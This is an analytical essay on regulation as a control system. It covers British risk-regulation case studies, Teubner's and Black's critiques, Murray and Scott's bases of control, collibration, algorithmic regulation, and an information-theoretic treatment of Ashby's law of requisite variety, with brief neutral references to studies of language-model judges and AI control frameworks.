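Delay was the most common tactic. When the government began naming food suppliers, it told them at least eight weeks in advance and published only once a year, so a supplier could claim to have fixed the problem long ago. The police rebutted demands for disclosure in court. They also explained their management of offenders to local residents before anyone could complain, which Hood and Rothstein call "prebuttal". Central government moved responsibility for air quality to local authorities in 1995.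 A local authority that missed its benzene target could then defend itself by producing an action plan. Probation staff acquired checklists that served much the same purpose. A few councils abandoned the service altogether by refusing to house released offenders.

An organisation's position affected which component it wanted to make more transparent. Food companies in competitive markets asked for more transparency about how officials set standards, because they wanted to influence the standards, but opposed it in enforcement, where publication could embarrass them. A reform can therefore require the standard-setting committee to publish its minutes while leaving test results confidential, and both supporters and opponents will describe the regime as more open.

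Some of the defensive tactics also did good. The police brought other agencies into joint decisions partly to spread the blame if something went wrong, but this also led the agencies to exchange information they had previously kept to themselves. Hood and Rothstein argue that anyone designing a regime should expect organisations to filter demands for openness, though they do not argue against openness itself.

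### How far nine cases can go

The nine cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because they cover only six hazards (radon, benzene and pesticides each appear twice) and the authors chose them instead of drawing them at random. The authors also devised the categories, did the scoring and assessed the explanations. Hood and Rothstein admit that scoring openness "is certainly not an exact science". A researcher who has three explanations, and can attribute anything they don't explain to the inner life of regimes, can find a plausible story for almost any pattern after the fact. The individual histories are more convincing than the general comparison, because a reader can check who knew what and what they did about it.

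All nine regimes are British, which is partly an advantage. *Mobilizing risk* (Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues, 2015), which later compared food safety with workplace safety in the UK, points out that staying within one country rules out legal culture, national policy style and political system as explanations for differences between regimes. It still found a large difference in standard setting. British law accepts some deaths at work if the employer took reasonable precautions, but businesses have an absolute duty not to sell food that is injurious to health. The disadvantage is that a single-country study can't show whether the same patterns hold elsewhere. Some may, since several European governments were also slow to tell the European Commission about pesticides in their water.

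Opinions differ even on the Dangerous Dogs Act, which many people treat as the standard example of a bad law. In *Assessing the Dangerous Dogs Act*, Baldwin, Hood and Rothstein (2000) applied the British government's own tests of good regulation to it. StrategicRisk, a magazine for risk managers, reports that they found the official evaluations of the Act to be flawed. According to Spark (2023), in *Striking the balance*, Hood suggests that as a regulatory law the Act is not the universal failure that people often make it out to be. Spark thinks it is fundamentally flawed because it concentrates on the dogs themselves. In *Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?*, Weir describes the addition of the American Bully XL to the banned list at the end of 2023 as another reaction to events, and the only reform of the Act on offer at the time.

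The cases show that a regime can be strict in one component and weak in another, so looking at the rule alone can be very misleading. They can't establish how often each component is the weak one, because that would need a much larger sample and a common scale for comparing, say, a missing laboratory with a timid inspector. Detectors were often weak. In four of the six areas in the table, nobody had a general duty to collect information at the outset, and monitoring was thin in both of the regimes described at length above. But standards were sometimes missing too. Benzene had no legal limit for most of that time, and Britain set its first statutory limits for pesticide residues in food only in 1988. A weak detector also makes it hard to judge the effector. Until somebody measured the pesticides in English water, nobody could know that suppliers were breaking the rule, or that ministers would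 excuse them.

### Risks to the regulator

*A theory of risk colonisation* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) later developed the finding about blame into a broader argument. *Colonised by Risk* (Rothstein, 2006), a short version for general readers, distinguishes *societal risks*, such as pollution or unsafe workplaces, from *institutional risks*, which are threats to the regulators themselves, such as losing their reputation, facing legal liability or failing at their job.

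Regulation inevitably fails sometimes, because budgets are limited, some firms disobey and the future is uncertain. Rothstein argues that in loosely run regimes these failures often went unnoticed until it was too late. In the early 1990s, for example, inspectors in British abattoirs did not properly enforce controls against BSE, the cattle disease. Closer scrutiny and auditing increased the risks to regulators themselves, because they had to record their failures, anticipate new ones and account for both.

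Describing their work in terms of risk gives regulators some protection. If an agency announces that it will inspect the most dangerous tenth of factories every year, an accident in one of the others is a possibility it accepted in advance. Rothstein thinks this is why independent regulators such as the US Environmental Protection Agency and the HSE developed formal risk assessment in the 1980s, and why officials came to treat offenders on probation, mental health patients and child welfare as problems of risk management. He calls the process *risk colonisation*. He attributes the growing interest in risk largely to the pressure on regulators to justify themselves, whereas other writers had attributed it to new kinds of danger or to scaremongering.

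In control-loop terms, a regulator runs an official loop to keep pollution or injuries below a standard and a second loop to keep blame below a level the organisation can survive. Both loops often use the same inspectors and forms.

This makes the argument hard to test, because a checklist can protect both children and the probation officer who filled it in. The two purposes can be distinguished only when they call for different actions, as they did in the paedophile regime. Local police and probation officers expected blame if someone they had rated as safe attacked a child. They therefore rated a large number of released offenders as high risk, which left councils and housing organisations with more high-risk offenders to manage. Rating nearly everybody as high risk protects officers fairly well from criticism, but nobody can then use the ratings to decide whom to watch.

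## Control without a central regulator: objections and alternatives

The main objection to cybernetic models is that they treat a regulator like a thermostat, which has complete control over the boiler and measures air that doesn't react to being measured. The models seem to assume that a regulator stands outside and above the people it regulates, sees what they are doing and can make them change. Real regulators depend on firms for information, on ministers for money and on courts for penalties, and firms adapt to whatever the regulator does. Regulators also have reputations to protect, as did the probation officers who rated nearly every offender as high risk.

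In *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (2002), Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, calls the traditional picture of regulation "centred". In this picture, only the state gives commands, it can make them work, and policy passes in a straight line from the government to those who carry it out. Black admits that critics of this picture are partly attacking a straw man. In the nine British cases, Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin described ministers waiving a legal limit and constables ignoring an Act of Parliament, which supports her point. To make a serious objection, critics have to show that such failures come from the way society works and would happen even with diligent inspectors and willing ministers.

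### Teubner's three ways to fail

The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner offers such a version. It draws on *autopoiesis*, a term biologists coined from the Greek for self-production to describe how a living cell keeps making its own parts. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied the idea to society, describing law, politics and the economy as separate systems that each respond to outside events only in their own terms. Law, for example, classifies conduct as lawful or unlawful, whatever the politicians who passed the statute hoped to achieve.

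Scott illustrates this with a regulatory statute that carries criminal penalties. Suppose it forbids factories to discharge a certain chemical into rivers. The ministers see the law as a promise to voters about clean water. The court that hears the first case applies the ordinary protections of a criminal trial and asks whether the prosecution has proved intent beyond reasonable doubt, which does not depend on the condition of the river. The company's finance director multiplies the likely fine by the chance of a conviction. If that comes to £50,000 a year and a filter costs £200,000, the company keeps discharging the chemical. All three have handled the law competently by their own standards, but it has not reduced the pollution.

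In the arsenic example, the standard, the reading and the correction all refer to the same quantity, arsenic concentration in micrograms per litre. In Teubner's view, a signal stops referring to the same quantity whenever it passes from one system to another, because the receiving system turns it into a question about something else.

Teubner concludes that regulation can fail in three ways, which he calls the regulatory trilemma. In the first, neither the law nor its target responds to the other, so nothing changes, as in the river example.

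In the second, the law damages what it regulates. Scott describes an industry in which the regulator and a few established firms settle most questions by negotiation, with the law in the background. When the government opens the market, new firms arrive and the old consensus breaks down. Disputes then go to lawyers and judges, who apply general principles of contract or administrative law that may have little to do with what the industry needs.

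The third kind of failure damages the law itself. If judges have to decide the fair price of electricity, contract law fills up with rules for particular industries and loses its coherence. Black describes the last two kinds of failure as the "destruction" of one system or the other, but Scott's milder word, "damage", seems closer to what has actually happened.

Teubner thinks regulation can still work. Systems sometimes fit each other well, as contract law fits market exchange, and he calls this *structural coupling*. He recommends that, instead of specifying behaviour in detail, legislators require organisations to set up procedures for controlling themselves. Scott gives the North Sea oil industry as an example. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, British regulators cut back detailed outside oversight and relied more on companies' own safety management.

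It's hard to say how much of this is true. Renate Mayntz, a German sociologist whom Black cites, accepts that organised parts of society often resist political control, but blames identifiable people who use their power to resist. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Changing who pays for compliance may help a great deal if somebody is protecting a budget, but should not help much if the trouble lies in translation. The pesticide case fits Mayntz's explanation better, because ministers understood the European limit and the regime began to work once households were paying for it. In the radon case, the inspectors fit Teubner's explanation better, because they turned a legal duty into a question about visible hazards and blameworthy employers. But the employers responded readily to a letter from the council, so their system can't have been very closed.

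The theory can also explain any outcome, because a law's failure can be attributed to a lack of communication between systems and its success to coupling between them. Scott, who is sympathetic to the theory, concedes that it is extremely hard to promote as a policy tool.

### Black's decentred account

Black draws an alternative from several literatures, including Teubner's work and Michel Foucault's writing on power. In her *decentred* account, control comes from many people and organisations acting on one another, and the state is only one of them. It rests on five ideas: social problems have complex causes, knowledge and power are spread among many people and organisations, the people whom governments want to regulate act in their own ways, everyone depends on one another, and the line between public and private has largely disappeared.

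Food poisoning from supermarket chicken is a problem of this kind. The farmer knows the flock, the slaughterhouse manager knows how fast the line runs, the supermarket knows the temperature of its lorries, and none of them knows what happens in the customer's kitchen. The supermarket can probably change the farmer's behaviour more easily than an inspector can, because it can stop buying. It also writes its own hygiene standards and pays private auditors to check compliance. The public regulator needs the supermarket's records, while the supermarket relies on the regulator to tell customers that chicken is safe. If the regulator tightens one rule, the others all adjust, and bacteria may turn up at a different point in the chain.

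Economists have long complained that firms know more than the government does, and the obvious remedy is a duty to report. Black's point about knowledge is broader, because if nobody has the whole picture, no reporting duty can obtain it. Some of the writers she draws on also argue that there are no objective facts about society to collect, since each organisation sees the world through its own categories. That seems too strong for the chicken, where a laboratory can count the bacteria, but it has some force when a regulator must measure "adequate" care.

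The account also helps identify unexpected regulators. Black mentions other scholars' argument that credit rating agencies such as Moody's regulate governments. An agency has criteria for a sound borrower, watches a government's finances, and can raise the interest the government pays by downgrading its bonds. These are the three components of the control loop, although no law gives the agency authority over the government.

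Black objects that the cybernetic definition of regulation covers every form of social control, including habits and culture that nobody designed. She also objects that it counts a system as control only if the system can keep things within the desired range, so researchers would have to find out whether a regime works before they could call it regulation. She prefers to define regulation as "the sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" according to standards or purposes and with a broad outcome in mind, which includes attempts that fail.

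But her definition also says that the attempt may involve standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification. She keeps these three components because without them scholars tend to study only the rules. She therefore objects mostly to the assumption that the state performs these functions, an assumption the cybernetic school had already begun to drop.

### Four bases of control and fifteen combinations

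The fullest reply from within the school was Murray and Scott's (2002) *Controlling the New Media*, a study of the internet, which many people at the time thought nobody could regulate. It builds on the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's 1999 argument that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning both the built environment and software code. Murray and Scott broaden these four and rename them hierarchy, community, competition and design. The broader terms cover, for example, a hierarchy run by a private body and schools that compete for pupils without a market. Murray and Scott then ask how each of the four would supply the three components of a control system.

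| | Hierarchy | Community | Competition | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | Law or other formal rules | Social norms | The ratio of price to quality, or its equivalent outside markets | Features built into objects or into social and administrative systems |
| Detector | Monitoring by agencies or third parties | What people notice in ordinary contact | Scattered buyers or clients, each watching for themselves | Contact between the feature and its surroundings |
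| Effector | Enforcement | Disapproval or ostracism | The sum of many decisions to buy, use or move elsewhere | The same contact, with no further action by anyone |

Real regimes combine elements from different columns. In Wales, council inspectors score restaurants for hygiene from 0 to 5, and restaurants must display the score at the entrance. The standard and the detector are hierarchical, but much of the pressure to improve is competitive, because it comes from customers who see a 1 on the door and eat somewhere else.

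Murray and Scott count 15 possible regimes from four bases. Four use a single base, six use two, four use three, and one uses all four. They exclude the combination in which all four are absent because they think some form of control affects every area of life.

The count records which bases are present but not what each one does. The Welsh scheme mixes hierarchy and competition. So does a regime in which customers complain about dirty restaurants and the council fines the owners, although customers are the detector there and the effector in Wales. If exactly one of the four bases supplies each of the three components, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements, and this finer count is more useful for finding where a regime is weak.

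Lessig claimed that architecture enforces itself. Murray and Scott reply that this is only partly right, and two of their examples show why it helps to consider standard setting, detectors and effectors separately. A parking bollard enforces itself once a planner has set the standard, although counting its contact with cars as a detector is a stretch. In the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards can see every prisoner, the building makes the prisoners visible, but guards must still watch them and step in when one misbehaves. Design therefore provides only part of the detector, and hierarchy provides the effector and the rest of the detector.

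The domain name system, which gives websites their addresses, is a case of hierarchy without a state. In the 1990s, speculators registered addresses containing famous trademarks, sometimes for as little as $25, and offered to sell them to the trademark owners. Other internet users called them "cybersquatters", but disapproval online did not affect the speculators' everyday lives. Going to court often cost more than buying the name. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that oversees the system, then made everyone who registered a name agree by contract to cheap online arbitration. The arbitration applied wherever the parties lived, which no national court could match. Critics complained that the arbitrators favoured trademark owners, so a private hierarchy can have the same faults as a public one.

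Murray and Scott also describe an attempt to overcome a regulator's ignorance. Around 2000, European governments had to decide which companies should receive radio spectrum for a new generation of mobile phones. Eight EU member states compared applications in "beauty contests", so officials had to guess who would use the spectrum best and what it was worth. Others held auctions, which left those judgements to the bidders. The British auction raised £22 billion, far more than the government had expected. But commentators disagreed about whether such prices would cripple the winners, and the German regulator soon suggested that operators might share the cost of their networks. Murray and Scott judge the use of competition here to have been generally less than successful. An auction can reveal what companies are willing to pay, but they may all misjudge what the spectrum is worth.

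Murray and Scott warn that their analysis of the four bases is not enough by itself to decide which controls to use, because people may comply with a control in one place and resist the same control in another. Their argument that governments need a wide range of controls relies on the law of requisite variety, which the next section covers.

### Contrived randomness

Murray and Scott chose the word "design" partly to include an idea of Hood's. In a 1996 article on how governments control their own officials, Hood used a theory of culture to distinguish four methods. Superiors can oversee officials, officials can compete, colleagues can watch one another, or the organisation can make life unpredictable for them. He called the last method *contrived randomness*. Its tools include unannounced inspections and moving officials between posts before they can form corrupt friendships.

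Contrived randomness deals with people who adapt to the regulator. Suppose an inspector visits a council depot every fourth year, and the manager can steal £1,000 worth of fuel a year unnoticed between visits. The manager steals for three years, stops for the fourth and is £3,000 better off. Now suppose the inspector draws lots, so that the chance of a visit is one in four every year and the average number of inspections stays the same. If being caught would cost the manager £20,000, the expected penalty is £5,000 a year, and stealing no longer pays.

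Randomness has drawbacks. The depot has a (3/4)<sup>4</sup>, or about 32 per cent, chance of getting no visit in four years, which would be alarming if the inspector were also checking the fuel tanks for leaks. Moving officials every year gives people less time to corrupt them, but the officials may leave before they learn who in the district is lying to them.

Hood and Scott used the idea with three colleagues in a 1999 study of regulation inside British government, where some public bodies oversee others. *Regulating Government in a ‘Managerial’ Age* (Hood and Scott, 2000) defines this kind of regulation as one organisation trying to shape another's behaviour, with official authority to do so and at arm's length. The regulator can issue general standards but can't give daily orders or move staff around, so an unannounced prison inspection is regulation, while moving prison staff without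 warning is ordinary management.

Hood and Scott weaken the picture of a regulator at the top by showing that regulators and governments control each other. They give the example of Nick Greiner, premier of the Australian state of New South Wales, who set up an independent commission against corruption that later brought him down. They also cite a 1977 American study that doubted whether a government could regulate itself as effectively as it regulates business. The Greiner case is one dramatic counterexample to that doubt.

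Contrived randomness is a weaker answer to the critics. It lets a regulator deter wrongdoing without knowing where it is happening, which helps with Black's problem of scattered knowledge. But someone in authority still has to make the random selection, and officials given a surprise posting have no say in it.

### Collibration

In *Manipulating Social Tensions* (1993), Dunsire, Hood's former teacher and collaborator, proposes a method of control that needs less authority. He observes that much of society polices itself because people with opposed interests hold each other back. Employers and unions, for example, resist each other without an official telling them to. A government that wants a different result can tip the balance slightly toward one side and let the contest continue. Dunsire calls this *collibration*, after the swinging of scales in balance, and compares it to a butcher's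 thumb on the scale.

Collibration can take three forms. *Canalizing* changes the rules of the contest. *Biasing* gives one party an advantage, such as information or money, without changing the rules. *Formalizing* brings together people who were not talking to each other, for example packaging manufacturers, refuse processors and environmentalists. A government can use any of Hood's four resources for any of these. Dunsire's examples include lower taxes on unleaded petrol, which left motorists free to choose, and guarantees that persuaded banks to lend to people they would otherwise have turned away.

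His Swedish example fits the control loop especially well. A law let safety delegates elected by the workers stop a machine they considered dangerous until an official inspector could confirm their judgement. The delegates stood next to the machines all day and had their own reasons to care about them. The government thus gained a detector and an effector in each workplace without employing anyone.

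Dunsire sets strict conditions for the method. The parties must be in a lasting conflict over something important, they must be roughly equal, and a push from one side must provoke a push from the other. Arms races and blood feuds don't qualify, because each move makes the next one worse. The government must also understand the conflict well and have a good idea of what its intervention will do. Dunsire suspected that these conditions held only in a handful of fairly pluralist societies. In Northern Ireland, he noted, any hint that the government favored one side provoked an extreme reaction from the other.

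Even where the conditions hold, the government can't push very far. Dunsire compares the process to a tug-of-war, in which better boots for two or three people might tip a close contest, but an extra person would ruin it. The results are also hard to control. When a British government made unions hold secret ballots before striking, it expected the members to be less militant than their leaders. Instead, the ballots turned into campaigns that mobilised the members.

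The effects also fade because people learn to exploit the new rules. A subsidy meant to even up a contest becomes a permanent commitment. In the worst case for the government, the rivals stop fighting and unite against it.

German health care shows that partial success is about what to expect. From the 1970s, the government tried to hold down costs by strengthening the health insurance funds in their bargaining with doctors. The funds were weak partly because they differed so much from one another, with premiums ranging from 8 to 15 per cent, so officials added clauses to health bills that made the funds more alike. Costs did not come down, but the doctors agreed to a cap on total fees, which protected the bargaining system that had served them well.

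Collibration suits governments that don't want to say exactly what they are aiming for, since the opposing sides argue out the standard between themselves. It also costs the government little, because those sides do the policing. These features appeal to ministers, but less to citizens who want to know whom to blame. Dunsire replies that most collibration needs a statute or public money and so leaves the usual public record, though he admits that this is less true of informal talks.

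Collibration is also the reply closest to Teubner's own advice, and Scott lists it among the indirect methods that follow from that advice. But Dunsire says it requires a good theory of the conflict, which brings back the problem of knowledge, because a government that can't predict how union members will vote can't adjust the balance finely.

### Yeung's eight forms of algorithmic regulation

Computers offer a different way round that problem by collecting far more data. In *Algorithmic regulation* (2018), the legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term for systems that continually gather data from whatever they regulate, compute what to do, and adjust their own operation towards a goal specified in advance. These systems run the control loop in software, and she classifies them by the same three components, with two options for each.

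The standard can be fixed or adapt as the system receives more data. The detector can register what has already happened or predict what will happen. The effector can act automatically or recommend an action to a person. Two options at each of three stages give eight forms.

Average-speed cameras that issue penalties automatically apply a fixed standard to past data. If a car covers 10 kilometres in five minutes, its average speed is 120 kilometres an hour. Where the limit is 100, the owner gets a fine but can at least check the arithmetic.

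The form that differs in all three respects uses an adaptive standard, makes predictions and gives recommendations. The Dutch tax authority used roughly this kind of system to select childcare benefit claims for checking. The software learned from earlier cases what a suspicious claim looked like, gave each new claim a risk score and passed the highest-scoring claims to officials without explaining the scores. It treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The software was only one cause, since the officials and the law were also very harsh, but it helped determine who came under suspicion.

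Yeung's concerns about legitimacy come from lawyers and from scholars who study surveillance and data. People often can't find out how such a system reached its decision, so they can't challenge it properly. The system needs constant surveillance, which gives its operators power over the people they watch. Data about the past can carry old discrimination into new decisions. Prediction also exposes people to suspicion for things they have not done. An official who sees a high score without reasons may simply agree with it, so recommender systems may not be much safer than automatic ones, even though a person makes the final decision.

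Algorithmic regulation also brings back the central regulator that the other replies had removed. A ride-hailing company can set a minimum rating for its drivers, collect scores from passengers and cut off anyone who falls below the minimum, all within one piece of software. The company comes closer than most government departments have to the position of a thermostat, outside and above the things it controls.

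### How far the replies succeed

These examples show that the loop doesn't need a single regulator at the top, since customers, rating agencies and Swedish safety delegates can each perform one of its functions. But this answer makes the model less useful for finding gaps. Murray and Scott hold that every area of life is subject to some form of control, so on their scheme one can always find something to call a detector, even if it is only gossip. Saying that nobody monitored radon in workplaces is informative only if a worried employee's occasional remark doesn't count as monitoring. The practical test is whether a detector is good enough for the standard it serves, and gossip fails that test for radon because it can't measure radon levels.

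It is less clear whether the alternatives work without a state behind them. Many scholars assume that firms regulate themselves because the government might otherwise step in. Scott notes that this assumption does not fit Japan very well, where trade associations often run their own controls with much less state involvement than in other rich countries. He treats this as a challenge to the assumption if such self-regulation is effective, though one country can't settle the matter. He also observes that governments tend to go back to commands when something goes badly wrong. After BSE in Europe and the collapse of the energy company Enron in the United States, they responded with stricter rules and stronger regulators, though the reaction to Piper Alpha was an exception.

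The replies do least to answer Teubner's argument. None of them shows that a command can pass from politics through the courts to a company and keep its meaning. Most concede that it often won't, and propose methods that depend less on it. This is sensible, but it grants part of his argument. Somebody also still has to choose the goal, whether a planner deciding where to put a bollard or a minister deciding which side to favour.

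When that somebody is not a government, its accountability is a further problem, which Black considers the most troubling and least worked out part of the decentred account. People expect a public regulator to be accountable, to hear objections and to give reasons. It isn't obvious that a supermarket or a rating agency owes them the same, and calling it a regulator doesn't prove that it does. A farmer who thinks a public hygiene rule is wrong can complain to a member of parliament, but if the rule is the supermarket's, the farmer can ask the buyer to reconsider or try to sell the chickens elsewhere.

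## Requisite variety: how one weak component limits the whole regime

Murray and Scott used the law of requisite variety to argue for combining many kinds of control. Under this law, which Ashby set out in 1956, a regulator's range of responses limits how steady it can keep outcomes. *Variety* means the number of distinguishable states something can take, such as the settings on a heater or the penalties open to a court. With a few simplifying assumptions, one can also use the law to calculate how much a weak detector, standard or effector limits the other two.

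### Ashby's law

Suppose a heater has two settings. The low one keeps a room 5 degrees warmer than the air outside, and the high one keeps it 10 degrees warmer. The table gives the room temperature on four kinds of day.

| Temperature outside | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 15 | 20 | 25 |

If the owner never adjusts the dial, the room takes four different temperatures. The owner can cut this to two, 10 and 20 degrees, by choosing high when it is 0 or 10 outside and low when it is 5 or 15. Two is the minimum with this heater because no temperature appears twice in the same column, which means each setting produces a given room temperature on only one kind of day. By the same reasoning, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Two more settings, adding 15 and 20 degrees, would let the owner keep the room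 at 20 on all four days.

Ashby usually measured variety in bits, which turn the division into a subtraction. Something with *n* equally likely states has log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits of variety, so the weather has 2 bits, the heater has 1, and at least 1 bit remains in the room. When some states are likelier than others, the measure is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability of each state. *Mutual information*, written *I*(*D*;*A*), is the amount by which knowing the response *A* reduces uncertainty about the disturbance *D*. If, under any fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes *E*, then

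*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *I*(*D*;*A*).

The proof uses the fact that anyone who knows the setting and the room temperature can work out the weather. For example, if the room is at 15 degrees on the low setting, it is 10 degrees outside. So once the response is known, the outcome must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance, whose remaining uncertainty is *H*(*D*) − *I*(*D*;*A*). The outcome is at least that uncertain when the response isn't known.

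Responses therefore help only if they depend on the disturbance. An owner who turned the dial at random would use both settings and achieve nothing. Ashby made this point by comparing the regulator to a telephone line. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, quotes his statement that a regulator's capacity "cannot exceed R's capacity as a channel of communication", where *R* is the regulator.

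### Three components in series

A regulatory regime handles information about conduct in three stages. The detector produces a report *S*, somebody compares it with the standard and reaches a verdict *V*, and the effector takes an action *A*. If each stage uses only what the previous stage passes on, the *data-processing inequality* applies. This standard result of information theory states that processing a message can't add information about its source. So *I*(*D*;*A*) can't exceed the smallest of *H*(*S*), *H*(*V*) and *H*(*A*), and the entropy left in the outcomes is at least *H*(*D*) minus that smallest value.

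This extension to three components is an illustration derived here from standard results. It is not a theorem of the regulation literature.

Suppose a regulator oversees chemical plants that leak into a river. A leak may be acid or solvent, small or large, and accidental or deliberate, which makes eight kinds. If they are equally likely, the plants' conduct has 3 bits of variety. Sensors in the river identify the chemical and the amount but not the cause, so their reports distinguish only four kinds (2 bits). The standard has two verdicts, lawful and unlawful (1 bit). The enforcement office can issue a warning, a fine, a repair order or a closure (2 bits), but it sees only the verdict. The standard has the least variety, so the regime can remove at most 1 of the 3 bits. At least 2 bits remain, which means at least four different outcomes for the river.

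| Reports | Verdicts | Sanctions | Smallest, in bits | Fewest outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

After a bad spill, a legislature might well give the office sixteen sanctions instead of four. The minimum would stay at four outcomes, because the office would still learn only whether the leak was unlawful and would have no basis for choosing among the sanctions. Sensors that also revealed the cause would not change the minimum. Allowing four verdicts would cut it to two outcomes. The reports and the sanctions would then both be limits, so improving only one of them would not reduce it further. Murray and Scott's advice to use a wide range of controls therefore helps only where the effector is the component with the least variety.

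The minimum of four outcomes in the example assumes that the stages run strictly in series. But enforcement officials often read the inspector's file as well as the verdict, and a judge usually hears the facts before passing sentence. If the office could read the sensor reports, the minimum would fall to two without any change to the standard. An agency loses this advantage if its inspectors can pass only a yes or no to its lawyers.

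The bound is also only a minimum, and a regime can do much worse. The chemical regulator might base its verdicts on the type of chemical when it was the amount that killed the fish. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* provides some experimental evidence, though from language models rather than government. A judge that scores each answer from 1 to 5 can transmit at most about 2.32 bits per answer, and the scores in the experiment carried 1.56. The study then tested other forms of report, including free text. Performance tracked the accuracy of the reports rather than their number of bits, and the study describes the capacity bound as "necessary but far from sufficient".

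### Amplifying the regulator and simplifying the regulated

Ashby and Beer describe two main remedies for a regulator with too little variety. It can amplify its own variety or reduce the variety of what it regulates.

The usual way to amplify is to let more people or machines detect problems and respond to them. The Swedish safety delegates did this for their government, and the computers that match tax returns with employers' reports do it for the IRS. Beer built his Viable System Model, a general plan for organisations, on layers that filter variety on its way up to management and amplify management's decisions on their way down. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI systems inside companies, highlights two other features of Beer's model. The first is that every operating unit contains the whole regulatory structure in miniature, so a chemical plant's night shift would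 have its own gauge, limit and shut-off valve. The second is an *algedonic channel* (from the Greek for pain and pleasure), which bypasses the hierarchy to carry severe warnings to whoever is accountable.

The chemical regulator could reduce the variety of what it regulates by approving only two designs of tank. Inspectors would then need to know the weak points of two designs instead of fifty, but a plant with a safer third design would not be allowed to use it.

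Approving two designs and summarising reports both reduce an official's paperwork, but only the first lowers *H*(*D*). Summarising lowers *H*(*S*) and leaves the plants unchanged. A monthly average, for instance, can conceal one afternoon of very bad readings. The algedonic channel is partly a safeguard against such summaries.

Ashby also mentions the possibility of discovering that conduct varies less than it appears to. If every large leak turned out to be deliberate and every small one accidental, there would be four kinds of leak instead of eight, and the regulator could tell the cause from the amount leaked. It would gain one bit from research alone. Another option Ashby mentions is lowering the standard, which he considered somewhat trivial. British ministers did this in the 1980s, when they let water suppliers exceed the European limit on pesticides. A regulator that can do none of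 these things has to choose which problems to neglect.

### Why a bollard escapes the bound

The bound requires that different disturbances give different outcomes under a fixed response. A parking bollard does not meet this condition, because it keeps the car out whether the driver is lazy, lost or late for a meeting. It removes all of this variety with a single response and no information about the driver.

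Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, classify control actions by their effect on a system's entropy. An action that sends many states to one reduces entropy even if the controller has observed nothing. They had already proved the general limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. If Δ*H* is the reduction in entropy, *X* the state of the system and *C* that of the controller, then

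Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> ≤ Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> + *I*(*X*;*C*).

The most that a closed loop can achieve is therefore the best reduction available without observing, plus the information it gathers.

Suppose the law requires every chemical plant to build a wall around its tanks, high enough to hold a large leak. The wall contains large and small leaks alike, so it removes 1 bit of variety before anyone reads a sensor. The original regulator, with its two verdicts, removes at most another bit. This leaves at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit, or two outcomes, the same as if the number of verdicts had been doubled instead. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, includes the same kind of term in its formula for Ashby's law and calls it buffering.

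A ban on one of the chemicals works in a similar way, provided that plants obey it. The regulator no longer has to find out how much leaked and why, only whether the chemical is on the site. There are two possible answers, so a detector and a standard with 1 bit each are enough. But the ban also removes differences that people value, since it treats a hospital supplier with a perfect record like everyone else.

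### How much of the argument survives

Many differences don't matter. The heater with two settings is good enough if any room temperature from 10 to 20 degrees will do. The chemical regulator succeeds with four outcomes if the river can tolerate all four. The arsenic regime works with a single number and two verdicts because the health risk depends mainly on the amount of arsenic, not on how it got there. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, nearly all of the benefit of showing the judge an instruction's requirements came from the first 63 per cent. The score for the whole feedback loop was −0.120 when the judge saw none of the requirements, +0.042 when it saw 63 per cent of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all.

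Heylighen and Joslyn argue that a controller does not always need as much variety as the disturbances it faces, contrary to a popular stronger version of the law. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, but uses these two actions to find food and avoid poison in a fairly complex environment.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law "a limited tautology". He argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contrary cases and may overlook good designs. Ashby would have accepted part of this, because he wrote that the law is about possible arrangements in a table and owes nothing to experiment. The law can still be useful, just as arithmetic helps accountants detect embezzlement without owing anything to experiment. But Dewhurst's warning about overlooked designs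 is fair, because someone who remembers only that a regulator needs variety will keep hiring inspectors and may never consider a passive barrier such as a wall.

Counting variety in an institution is much harder than counting the settings on a heater. A rule that requires "adequate" precautions formally allows two verdicts, but the reasons an inspector gives for a verdict may distinguish dozens of cases. The penalties listed in a statute are also a poor guide to a regulator's variety. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates a controller's *intrinsic variety*, which is what it can do, from its *effective variety*, which is what it will do, and notes that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. British constables, for example, could have enforced the Dangerous Dogs Act but mostly didn't. A response that comes too late also adds little effective variety.

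A measure in bits also depends on how common events are, not on how harmful they are. Suppose 93 per cent of leaks are small accidental spills of acid, and each of the other seven kinds makes up 1 per cent. The entropy of conduct falls from 3 bits to about 0.56. Subtracting one bit for the two verdicts gives a negative number, so the bound no longer rules anything out, even though one of the rare kinds may poison a town.

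The most serious difficulty is that firms react to regulation. In Ashby's table, disturbances do not depend on the regulator, but a plant manager who knows that only large leaks are unlawful can arrange several small ones. Their reactions can also help the regulator. Most firms obey most rules without ever meeting an inspector, which reduces the variety of conduct before the regulator detects or corrects anything. The bound takes *H*(*D*) as fixed and so leaves out deterrence, which is a large part of how regulation works.

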